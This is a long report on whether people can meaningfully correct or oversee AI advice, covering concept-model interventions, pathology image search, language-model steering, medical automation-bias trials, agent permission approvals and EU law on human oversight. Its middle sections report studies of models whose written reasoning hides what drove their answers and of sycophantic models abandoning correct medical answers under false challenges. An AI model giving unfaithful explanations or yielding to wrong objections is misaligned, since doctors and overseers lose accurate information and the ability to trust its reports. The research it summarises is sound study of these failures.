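Most tests of concept models still use automatic corrections, even when researchers call them human interventions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from a "human intervention" that inserts a typical concept of the correct answer into a written description of the image. This comes close to giving the model a hint, and a user who needed the model's help would not know which hint to give.

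Furby and colleagues ran two user studies, which they describe as the first to examine how people work with these models on a shared task. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as either a harmless growth or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts and whether the growth was malignant. It was right on 70% of these images. Participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's diagnosis update.

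Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. The concept scores were generally at least as accurate as before, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The study was far too small to detect a moderate benefit, and participants chose whether to use the sliders, but it showed no sign of the large gains found in the simulations.

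The researchers suspect that the model relied on different concepts from those the doctors considered important. The number of concepts may also matter, since doctors who made changes adjusted two or three per image and left about 20 scores as they were. Dermatologists can often diagnose a growth by looking at it, so a correct answer about its texture adds little to what they already know.

In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. One version read some cards badly. Of the 52 players who had sliders for making corrections, 23 used them. With the less accurate model and no heat maps, players who made corrections chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who had sliders but didn't use them. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. Overall, the improvement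 was not statistically significant.

Players agreed with the model more often after moving the sliders. In games where they made changes, they agreed with 76.7% of its first suggestions and 83.3% of its final ones. Furby and colleagues warn of over-trust, because the extra agreement improved results only for players with the less accurate model. Players who have adjusted the inputs may feel that the new suggestion is partly their own.

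Users can also make wrong corrections, and the few available figures suggest that these could lower accuracy considerably. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2% by strengthening the concepts that were present. Accuracy was only 53.5% in a control test where the changes did not match the concepts' meanings. Real users would make fewer mistakes than that, but even occasional ones would reduce the gains that simulated experts achieve.

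Corrections seem more promising when the user is the best authority on the concept, as readers are on their own interests. A dermatologist, like a model, can be wrong about the texture of a growth. Furby and colleagues cite a study of a system that recommended documents based on a list of each person's interests. When people edited the lists, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate.

### Steering a search for similar tissue

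In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues gave pathologists control over which images a network found, rather than over a diagnosis. Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, and when they are unsure about a sample, they often compare it with earlier cases. The Google researchers built a search tool called SMILY that finds similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses.

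SMILY uses a deep network to turn each image into 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Images with similar features get nearby coordinates, and the search returns the nearest ones. But what counts as similar depends on the question. A pathologist may care about the shape of one small gland while the network matches the large area of tissue around it. SMILY therefore offers three ways to redirect a search without retraining the network.

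To refine a search by region, the pathologist draws a box around the gland. The tool computes coordinates for only the contents of the box, so the surrounding tissue no longer affects the search. It then looks for past images, cropped to a similar size, with nearby coordinates.

Some features, such as a pattern that runs through the whole sample, don't fit in a box. The pathologist can refine by example instead, marking results that show the pattern. The tool averages their coordinates and searches around that point, ignoring the original image. If the marked examples also share something irrelevant, the search will match on that too.

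To refine by concept, the pathologist moves a slider labelled with a feature such as "fused glands", where neighbouring glands have run together. To create the sliders, two pathologists labelled 100 images with the features they contained. A simple model then found the direction from images without fused glands towards images with them. Moving the slider shifts the starting point of the search in that direction. If each image had two coordinates instead of 128, the search might start at (0.2, 0.6), and the direction for fused glands might be (0.8, 0.6). Moving the slider to +0.5 would add half of that direction, so the tool would search around (0.6, 0.9).

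The slider moves only the starting point of a search, although its direction comes from a probe and so seems to give users a control that an ordinary network lacks. The pathologist can see at once whether the new images show more fused glands. If the same shift changed a risk score from 6% to 12%, nobody could tell from the score whether fused glands were the reason.

The researchers first tested whether each tool found results that showed more of the intended feature. Pathologists rated how strongly the feature appeared on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which results were which.

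| Tool | Images searched | Average rating without the tool | Average rating with it | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images each, using SMILY for three and a plain list of similar images for the other three. The researchers had chosen images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. On seven-point scales, participants rated the usefulness of the images they found at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the plain list, and their effort at 2.8 and 3.3 respectively. Frustration did not differ. All 12 preferred SMILY, and they also trusted it more, rating its capability at 6.0 compared with 4.7 for the list, and its benevolence, roughly whether it seemed to serve their interests, at 5.8 compared with 2.6.

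Diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the interfaces. Each interface had only 36 readings, and a rough calculation suggests the study could have missed a difference in accuracy of about 20 percentage points. The study is good evidence that pathologists like directing a search and find it useful, but it cannot show whether patients would get better diagnoses.

Some pathologists used the tools to investigate the network. When SMILY returned images of a condition they had not considered, they wondered whether they had missed something or the search had gone wrong. Cropping out a suspicious gland and searching again helped them decide. Others moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to see where their sample lay between two cancer grades. One worried about steering the results towards an answer they already had in mind, a concern Cai and colleagues share.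 A pathologist who keeps refining the search until the results match a first impression may mistake them for independent support.

Later work gives less reason to expect such tools to improve accuracy when the model also suggests an answer. In a 2024 study that Furby and colleagues describe, people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could choose which parts of the image the model should focus on were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people who received fixed predictions. They often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. SMILY's users had to reach their own diagnosis from the images it found, which may have kept them from simply accepting an answer. None of these studies directly compared tools that suggest an answer with tools that don't.

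### When a control is meaningful

A control is meaningful if moving it changes the intended factor, changes little else, and has an effect the user can predict. A hospital can check all three before doctors rely on the control.

One way to check whether a control changes the intended factor is to have experts judge the result without knowing the control's setting, as Cai and colleagues did. The fused-glands slider did well on this test. A heat map fails it because it gives the user nothing to adjust, and a leaking concept score may not pass because the number labelled "bone spur" also reflects something else.

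Checking whether a control has side effects requires looking at cases the model already got right. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the researchers strengthened only concepts that were present, yet this turned 2.7% of correct predictions into errors on a large collection of everyday images and 9.9% on images of birds. Cai and colleagues tested for side effects by showing a pathologist the search results and asking which feature the slider controlled. When it controlled fused glands, the pathologist named that feature and three others. Two of those three tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue, so some overlap was probably unavoidable.

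Researchers have paid less attention to whether users can predict what a control will do. The fused-glands slider surprised users at its highest setting, where it sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that looked like extremely fused glands. Blackjack players with the less accurate model reversed 45 of their 159 slider changes. They may have been exploring, or the model may not have responded as they expected. Researchers could test this directly by asking users to write down what they expect before they move the control, much as Chen and colleagues asked people to predict what a set of rules would output.

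A hospital would also need to test the combinations of corrections its doctors are likely to make. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check. A knee model might respond sensibly when a doctor corrects both spurs and narrowing, but badly when the doctor has time to correct only one.

Passing all three tests does not guarantee better decisions. Feddersen's forecasters could redraw the Monday effect as they intended, but they still made their forecasts worse. To find out whether concept sliders help doctors grade knee X-rays, a hospital would have to compare doctors' final grades with and without the sliders, using X-rays whose correct grades a panel of specialists had already agreed on.

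## What users control when a language model gives the advice

A doctor who uses a concept bottleneck model can set the bone-spur score to zero and see how the grade changes. A language model has no such score, but the doctor can ask it in ordinary words to ignore the spurs. Whether this request gives the doctor effective control depends on what it changes inside the model, though it seems to offer more control than adjusting a score does.

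In an invented example, a doctor describes a 70-year-old man with chest pain to a language model and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The model answers that he is having a heart attack and cites his slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The doctor wants the model to give this test less weight because the man's kidneys are failing, which can also raise troponin, and his level has been the same for a year.

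The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts the whole conversation so far into numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The troponin result is only a few tokens among hundreds, and the layers mix its influence with that of all the others.

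### What each control changes

The doctor could add an instruction to give the troponin little weight because of the man's kidneys. This changes the model's input but not the model. Every later token depends partly on the new instruction, so the answer will probably move in the intended direction, but this isn't guaranteed. The model might mention the kidneys and still rank a heart attack first, or it might overcorrect and play down his other symptoms. The word "kidneys" may also lead it to suggest diagnoses unrelated to troponin, which could be useful but isn't what the doctor asked for.

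If the doctor deletes the test result and starts a new conversation, the model cannot use the result unless another phrase in the notes gives it away. But this removes the test's influence entirely, when the doctor only wanted to reduce it. Deleting the result is more useful for checking whether the instruction to give it less weight works. The doctor can run the case with the result, without it, and with the result plus the instruction, several times each. If the instruction is working, the third set of answers should fall somewhere between the other two.

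Regenerating an answer makes new random draws from the same model with the same input. Suppose the model gives a heart attack a probability of 70%, pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) 20% and acid reflux 10%, and that each diagnosis is a single token. A doctor who asks for three answers has a 66% chance of getting at least one that doesn't name a heart attack. Choosing that answer might feel like correcting the model, but regenerating doesn't change how much the troponin result counts.

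Sampling settings control how the software draws tokens. The main one is temperature, *T*. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, then

probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*.

| Temperature | Heart attack | Pericarditis | Acid reflux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

A low temperature makes answers more repeatable and a high one makes them more varied, but the order of the diagnoses from most to least likely stays the same. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens before the model picks one. Users can't use either setting to make one test result count for less.

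When a doctor objects to a language model's diagnosis by raising a point about the patient's kidneys, the model's first answer and the doctor's reply are both added to the input. The next answer then depends on both the point about the kidneys and the fact that the doctor disagreed, so the doctor cannot tell which of them changed the diagnosis.

The last control is activation steering, in which a developer adds or subtracts some of a concept's direction in a language model's activations while the model is writing. This works like Cai and colleagues' fused-glands slider. A doctor who uses a commercial chatbot generally can't steer the model this way, because it requires access to the model's activations.

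### Prompting compared with steering

Steering a model sounds more precise than asking it to change, and much of the interest in steering has centred on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If one of these features represents heart tests, someone could in principle turn that feature down.

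The benchmark *AxBench* (January 2025) compared steering methods with simpler ones on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting, or asking for the concept in words, did best, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partially rebutted this result. It used a supervised method to choose and label the autoencoders' features, and the autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, which retrains a model by adding a small number of new weights. Some of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from adjusting the wrong features. This does not show that autoencoders beat prompting, which also needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

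The doctor can't learn much about troponin from either comparison. Part of AxBench's score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 2, of how clearly a concept appears in a passage, regardless of grammar or logic. A model steered away from troponin could stop mentioning the test and still rank a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis because of the result. That would be worse than no control, because the model would appear to the doctor to have ignored the test. A better experiment would change only the troponin result in many cases and measure how much the diagnosis changes with and without steering.

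### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The doctor could also ask the model how much the troponin counted. The model would write its answer the same way it writes any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the diagnosis. Reasoning models differ somewhat because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps become part of the input for the final answer and so can influence it, but they can still leave out something that mattered.

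To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They then take the cases where the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning. The two DeepSeek-R1 figures differ by 20 points, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the choice of hints and questions.

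*Lie to Me* (March 2026) reviews later tests. In one, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. The review also describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into a step, that step probably wasn't producing the answer.

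Planted hints are unusual, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, but they still showed some unfaithful reasoning. The results are a reason not to assume that a model's stated reasons are complete, but most of the models tested are now old, so the results are poor evidence of how often the newest models leave something out.

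An argument can help a doctor even if it played no part in producing the answer, because the doctor can check it against the patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology study in which explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A doctor can check in the record whether the troponin has risen since yesterday, but has to rerun the case without the troponin to test a claim that it counted for little in the model's answer.

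### When the model agrees with an objection

Suppose the doctor replies that the model has given too much weight to the troponin. The model writes that the doctor is right and moves acid reflux to the top of its list. It might have made the same change for a doctor who was wrong, so the change doesn't show that the model reweighed the evidence. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a shift towards the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy.

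In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 500 medical questions in August 2026. For each question they wrote a plausible false claim, which a physician checked. In one arrangement, the model answered first, and if it was right, the user challenged the answer with the false claim. They varied who the user claimed to be and what evidence the user offered, and ran every combination ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how often a model dropped a correct answer after the challenge.

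| Model | All users | User claims no medical training | User claims to be a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.7% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.6% | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.5% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 14.1% | 9.8% | 20.8% |
| All five | 7.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

When users who said they were physicians challenged correct answers, the model changed about 90 of every 1,000 to wrong ones. Some deference to physicians makes sense, since they are probably right more often than lay people, but in this experiment the challenges were always wrong. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the overall rate of these changes only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

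An objection with no evidence worked better than one with invented evidence. The models yielded 8.7% of the time when the user offered no support, 6.6% when the user cited one invented source and 5.7% when the user cited invented guidelines. The models' written reasoning suggests why. They spent more of it assessing the sources when the user cited them, and when they did not yield, their reasoning often returned to their first answer. This explanation is weaker evidence than the rates because it relies on the models' stated reasons.

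The averages are a poor guide to any single case, because the rate varied more between questions than between models. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best result, also judged all the answers, including its own. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 480, so serious bias towards its own answers is unlikely.

When the false claim came in the user's first message instead, the models endorsed it only 2.5% of the time. That suggests the doctor should mention the kidneys at the start rather than object afterwards. But Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study, SycEval (2025), used questions from the same collection and found the opposite. Repeating an objection probably doesn't help either, because a model's eventual agreement doesn't confirm that the objection is correct. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (October 2026) cites studies in which many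 models gave way at the first challenge in medical conversations, and one in which models increasingly gave way under continued pressure in general conversation.

The more often a model accepts wrong objections, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that an objection is right. Suppose 60% of a doctor's objections are right and the model accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 60% to 87%. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the chance rises only to 63%. The two models would seem much the same to the doctor, since both usually agree.

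Developers could tell a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees. *MedPRESS*, a benchmark from August 2026, includes prompts that instruct models to ignore a user's later comments and corrections. If such a prompt worked perfectly, the model would also ignore the doctor's good point about the kidneys. It seems better for the doctor to start a new conversation and state the fact about the kidneys without saying which diagnosis they prefer, so that the model has the medical information without the disagreement.

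### Doctors who could reject the advice

The doctor can ignore whatever the model writes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources. The later trial by Everett and colleagues did find a gain, whether the doctor or the AI went first. Neither trial was designed to measure what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

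*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

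Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged 28 points in each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

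A trial reported in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

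The rating for each case was the average from three language models of different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. This method probably works unusually well on planted errors, because the rating models were unlikely to make the same mistakes themselves. But models trained on similar texts may share each other's natural mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green for wrong advice.

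Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's natural errors in August 2026. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study was not a randomised trial, and a second look at the question may account for some of the changes.

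The citations made the physicians more willing to adopt the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no support for the model's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they did. These last two groups are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support for the model's.

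Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as the model by coincidence, which can make their reliance on it look worse than it is. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this in a trial where 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed suggestions on screen, which the doctors could override. In the rest, it ran in the background and the doctors didn't see its suggestions.

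Doctors listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion could therefore account for only about 17 points of the 55.8%, and that difference was not statistically significant. The company that makes the assistant took part in the research, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic.

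The largest trial found the opposite problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from GPT-4o, set to a temperature of 0.1. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model read the officer's notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could accept, modify or disregard.

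Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients when officers had the advice and 2.0% when they didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with the advice wrote better notes, and in a sample of 2,000 consultations, reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

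A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 28% of these decisions were justified. Even if the officers had rejected all 42 pieces of unsafe advice outright, the other 190 pieces they rejected would have been at least neutral.

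The panel presumably knew less than the officers about what a patient could afford or had said in the room, so some of the decisions it judged unjustified may have been sensible, but it is hard to explain most of them that way. The Pakistani doctors lost accuracy because they relied on advice that was wrong in half of their cases, and the Kenyan officers often disregarded advice that was seldom unsafe. A hospital that trained its staff to be more sceptical because of the first trial could lead them to disregard even more safe advice. It should first measure how often its own model is wrong and what its staff do in those cases.

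### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

If the model in the example could also order blood tests and book a bed, the doctor would have to decide which of these actions to check. Software that can take such actions is called an agent. The most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default.

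Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

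That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stop the actions that matter. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also helps only if it comes in time. Across Anthropic's wider business, including agents that other companies built, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications itself, often without seeing what safeguards the other companies had.

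In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive user would approve 99% if only one command in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

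An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify making the checker the default instead of manual approval on several of its plans. The company was defending a product decision with its own data, and the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Developers are probably more careful with their own files, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

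Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. When reviewing a plan, users make one decision about the direction of the work, which they are likely to have a view on, while a permission request often concerns a routine command in the middle of the job. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that such reviews will work better if people haven't clicked through 50 routine requests that day.

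## The European Union's requirement that a person can override

The European Union's AI Act will require that a person can override what it calls high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts important decisions that a machine makes on its own. Both laws may apply when a bank turns someone down because of a credit score.

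### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act divides duties between a provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys credit software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The provider's main duty here is in Article 14. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

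- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. They must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

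The duty on automation bias is modest, because staying aware of a tendency is easier than resisting it. The physicians in Pakistan scored lower when they were given flawed advice, despite their training.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. But this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those settings can lead to someone losing their liberty.

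The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the duty to monitor.

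If the software gives a loan officer no way to change its recommendation, the provider has probably failed in its duty. The bank is at fault if the software has an override button but the bank never taught its staff when to use it.

Neither article requires anyone to show that overrides improve decisions. A regulator could perhaps interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring this, but the article sets no test.

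### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the new dates.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
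|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service on the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore buy credit software in November 2027 and use it for years without any of the features in Article 14, and it would have a reason to avoid a major redesign. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs have not changed.

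### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

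The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank could have an employee approve each automated refusal and then claim that a human had decided. A credit agency could say that it decides nothing because it only supplies a score.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second claim. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

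Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly, so that it can include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. The effects were significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it is already making an automated decision.

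The judges also wanted to close a gap that could leave applicants without an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the prohibition applies even if nobody complains. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

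The ruling's scope is less clear. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The score might not count as a decision if a lender approved a fifth of its low-scoring applicants, and the CJEU did not specify a percentage. A high refusal rate also doesn't show that staff follow the score blindly, since they may have read every file and agreed with the score.

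Placing the decision at the agency complicates human intervention, because the applicant may need help from both the agency and the bank. An agency employee can correct the score but can't grant the loan, while the bank employee who can grant it may not know what the score contains.

### A loan officer who can override but doesn't

In an invented example, a bank considers lending a woman €10,000. It will earn €600 if she repays and lose €6,000 if she defaults. If *d* is her chance of default, the loan is worth making when

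600 × (1 − *d*) > 6,000 × *d*,

which means when *d* is below about 9.1%. The software puts her risk at 14% and recommends refusal. An officer looks into the file and finds that some of the debts belong to another woman with the same name. Without them, her risk is 5%, and the bank can expect to gain 0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 6,000 = €270 from the loan.

The officer has an override button and knows how to use it. But the bank pays officers a €20 bonus for each loan that a customer repays, and deducts €1,000 when a loan they approved against the recommendation defaults. If the officer overrides the recommendation for a customer with a 5% risk of default, the expected result is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000, a personal loss of €31. The officer gains from an override only when the risk is below 2%. If the officer refuses the loan instead, no one will find out that the refusal was a mistake.

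The same officer may have only twelve minutes for each application, when tracing the debts would take an hour. Or the score may arrive as a number with no explanation, so nobody discovers the mistake. In all these cases, the officer has the power to override that Article 14 describes.

Article 26 comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires that the people overseeing a system have the necessary authority and support. It is hard to argue that an officer who loses €1,000 for a reasonable override has them. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum review time and no rule about bonuses. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "support".

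### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't reliably do what laws like these ask of them. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion. Seven go further and require human involvement to be "meaningful".

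Green thinks the restrictions on solely automated decisions are the weakest, because organizations can avoid them by adding a token human. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this loophole a year later, but only for scores that others rely on heavily. The restrictions also don't cover most controversial public systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision.

None of the seven stricter policies defines "meaningful", but Green finds three common elements, and he sets evidence against each of them:

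- Reviewers must be able to override. Green cites experiments in which people's decisions about when to depart from an algorithm were typically wrong, and studies of judges whose overrides tended to be harsher on defendants.
- Reviewers must understand the system. In the studies he reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones.
- Reviewers must weigh all the relevant information and not lean on the algorithm. He reports that automation bias persists after training, and that people shown a risk score in simulated court cases gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

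He adds that such results are likely because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

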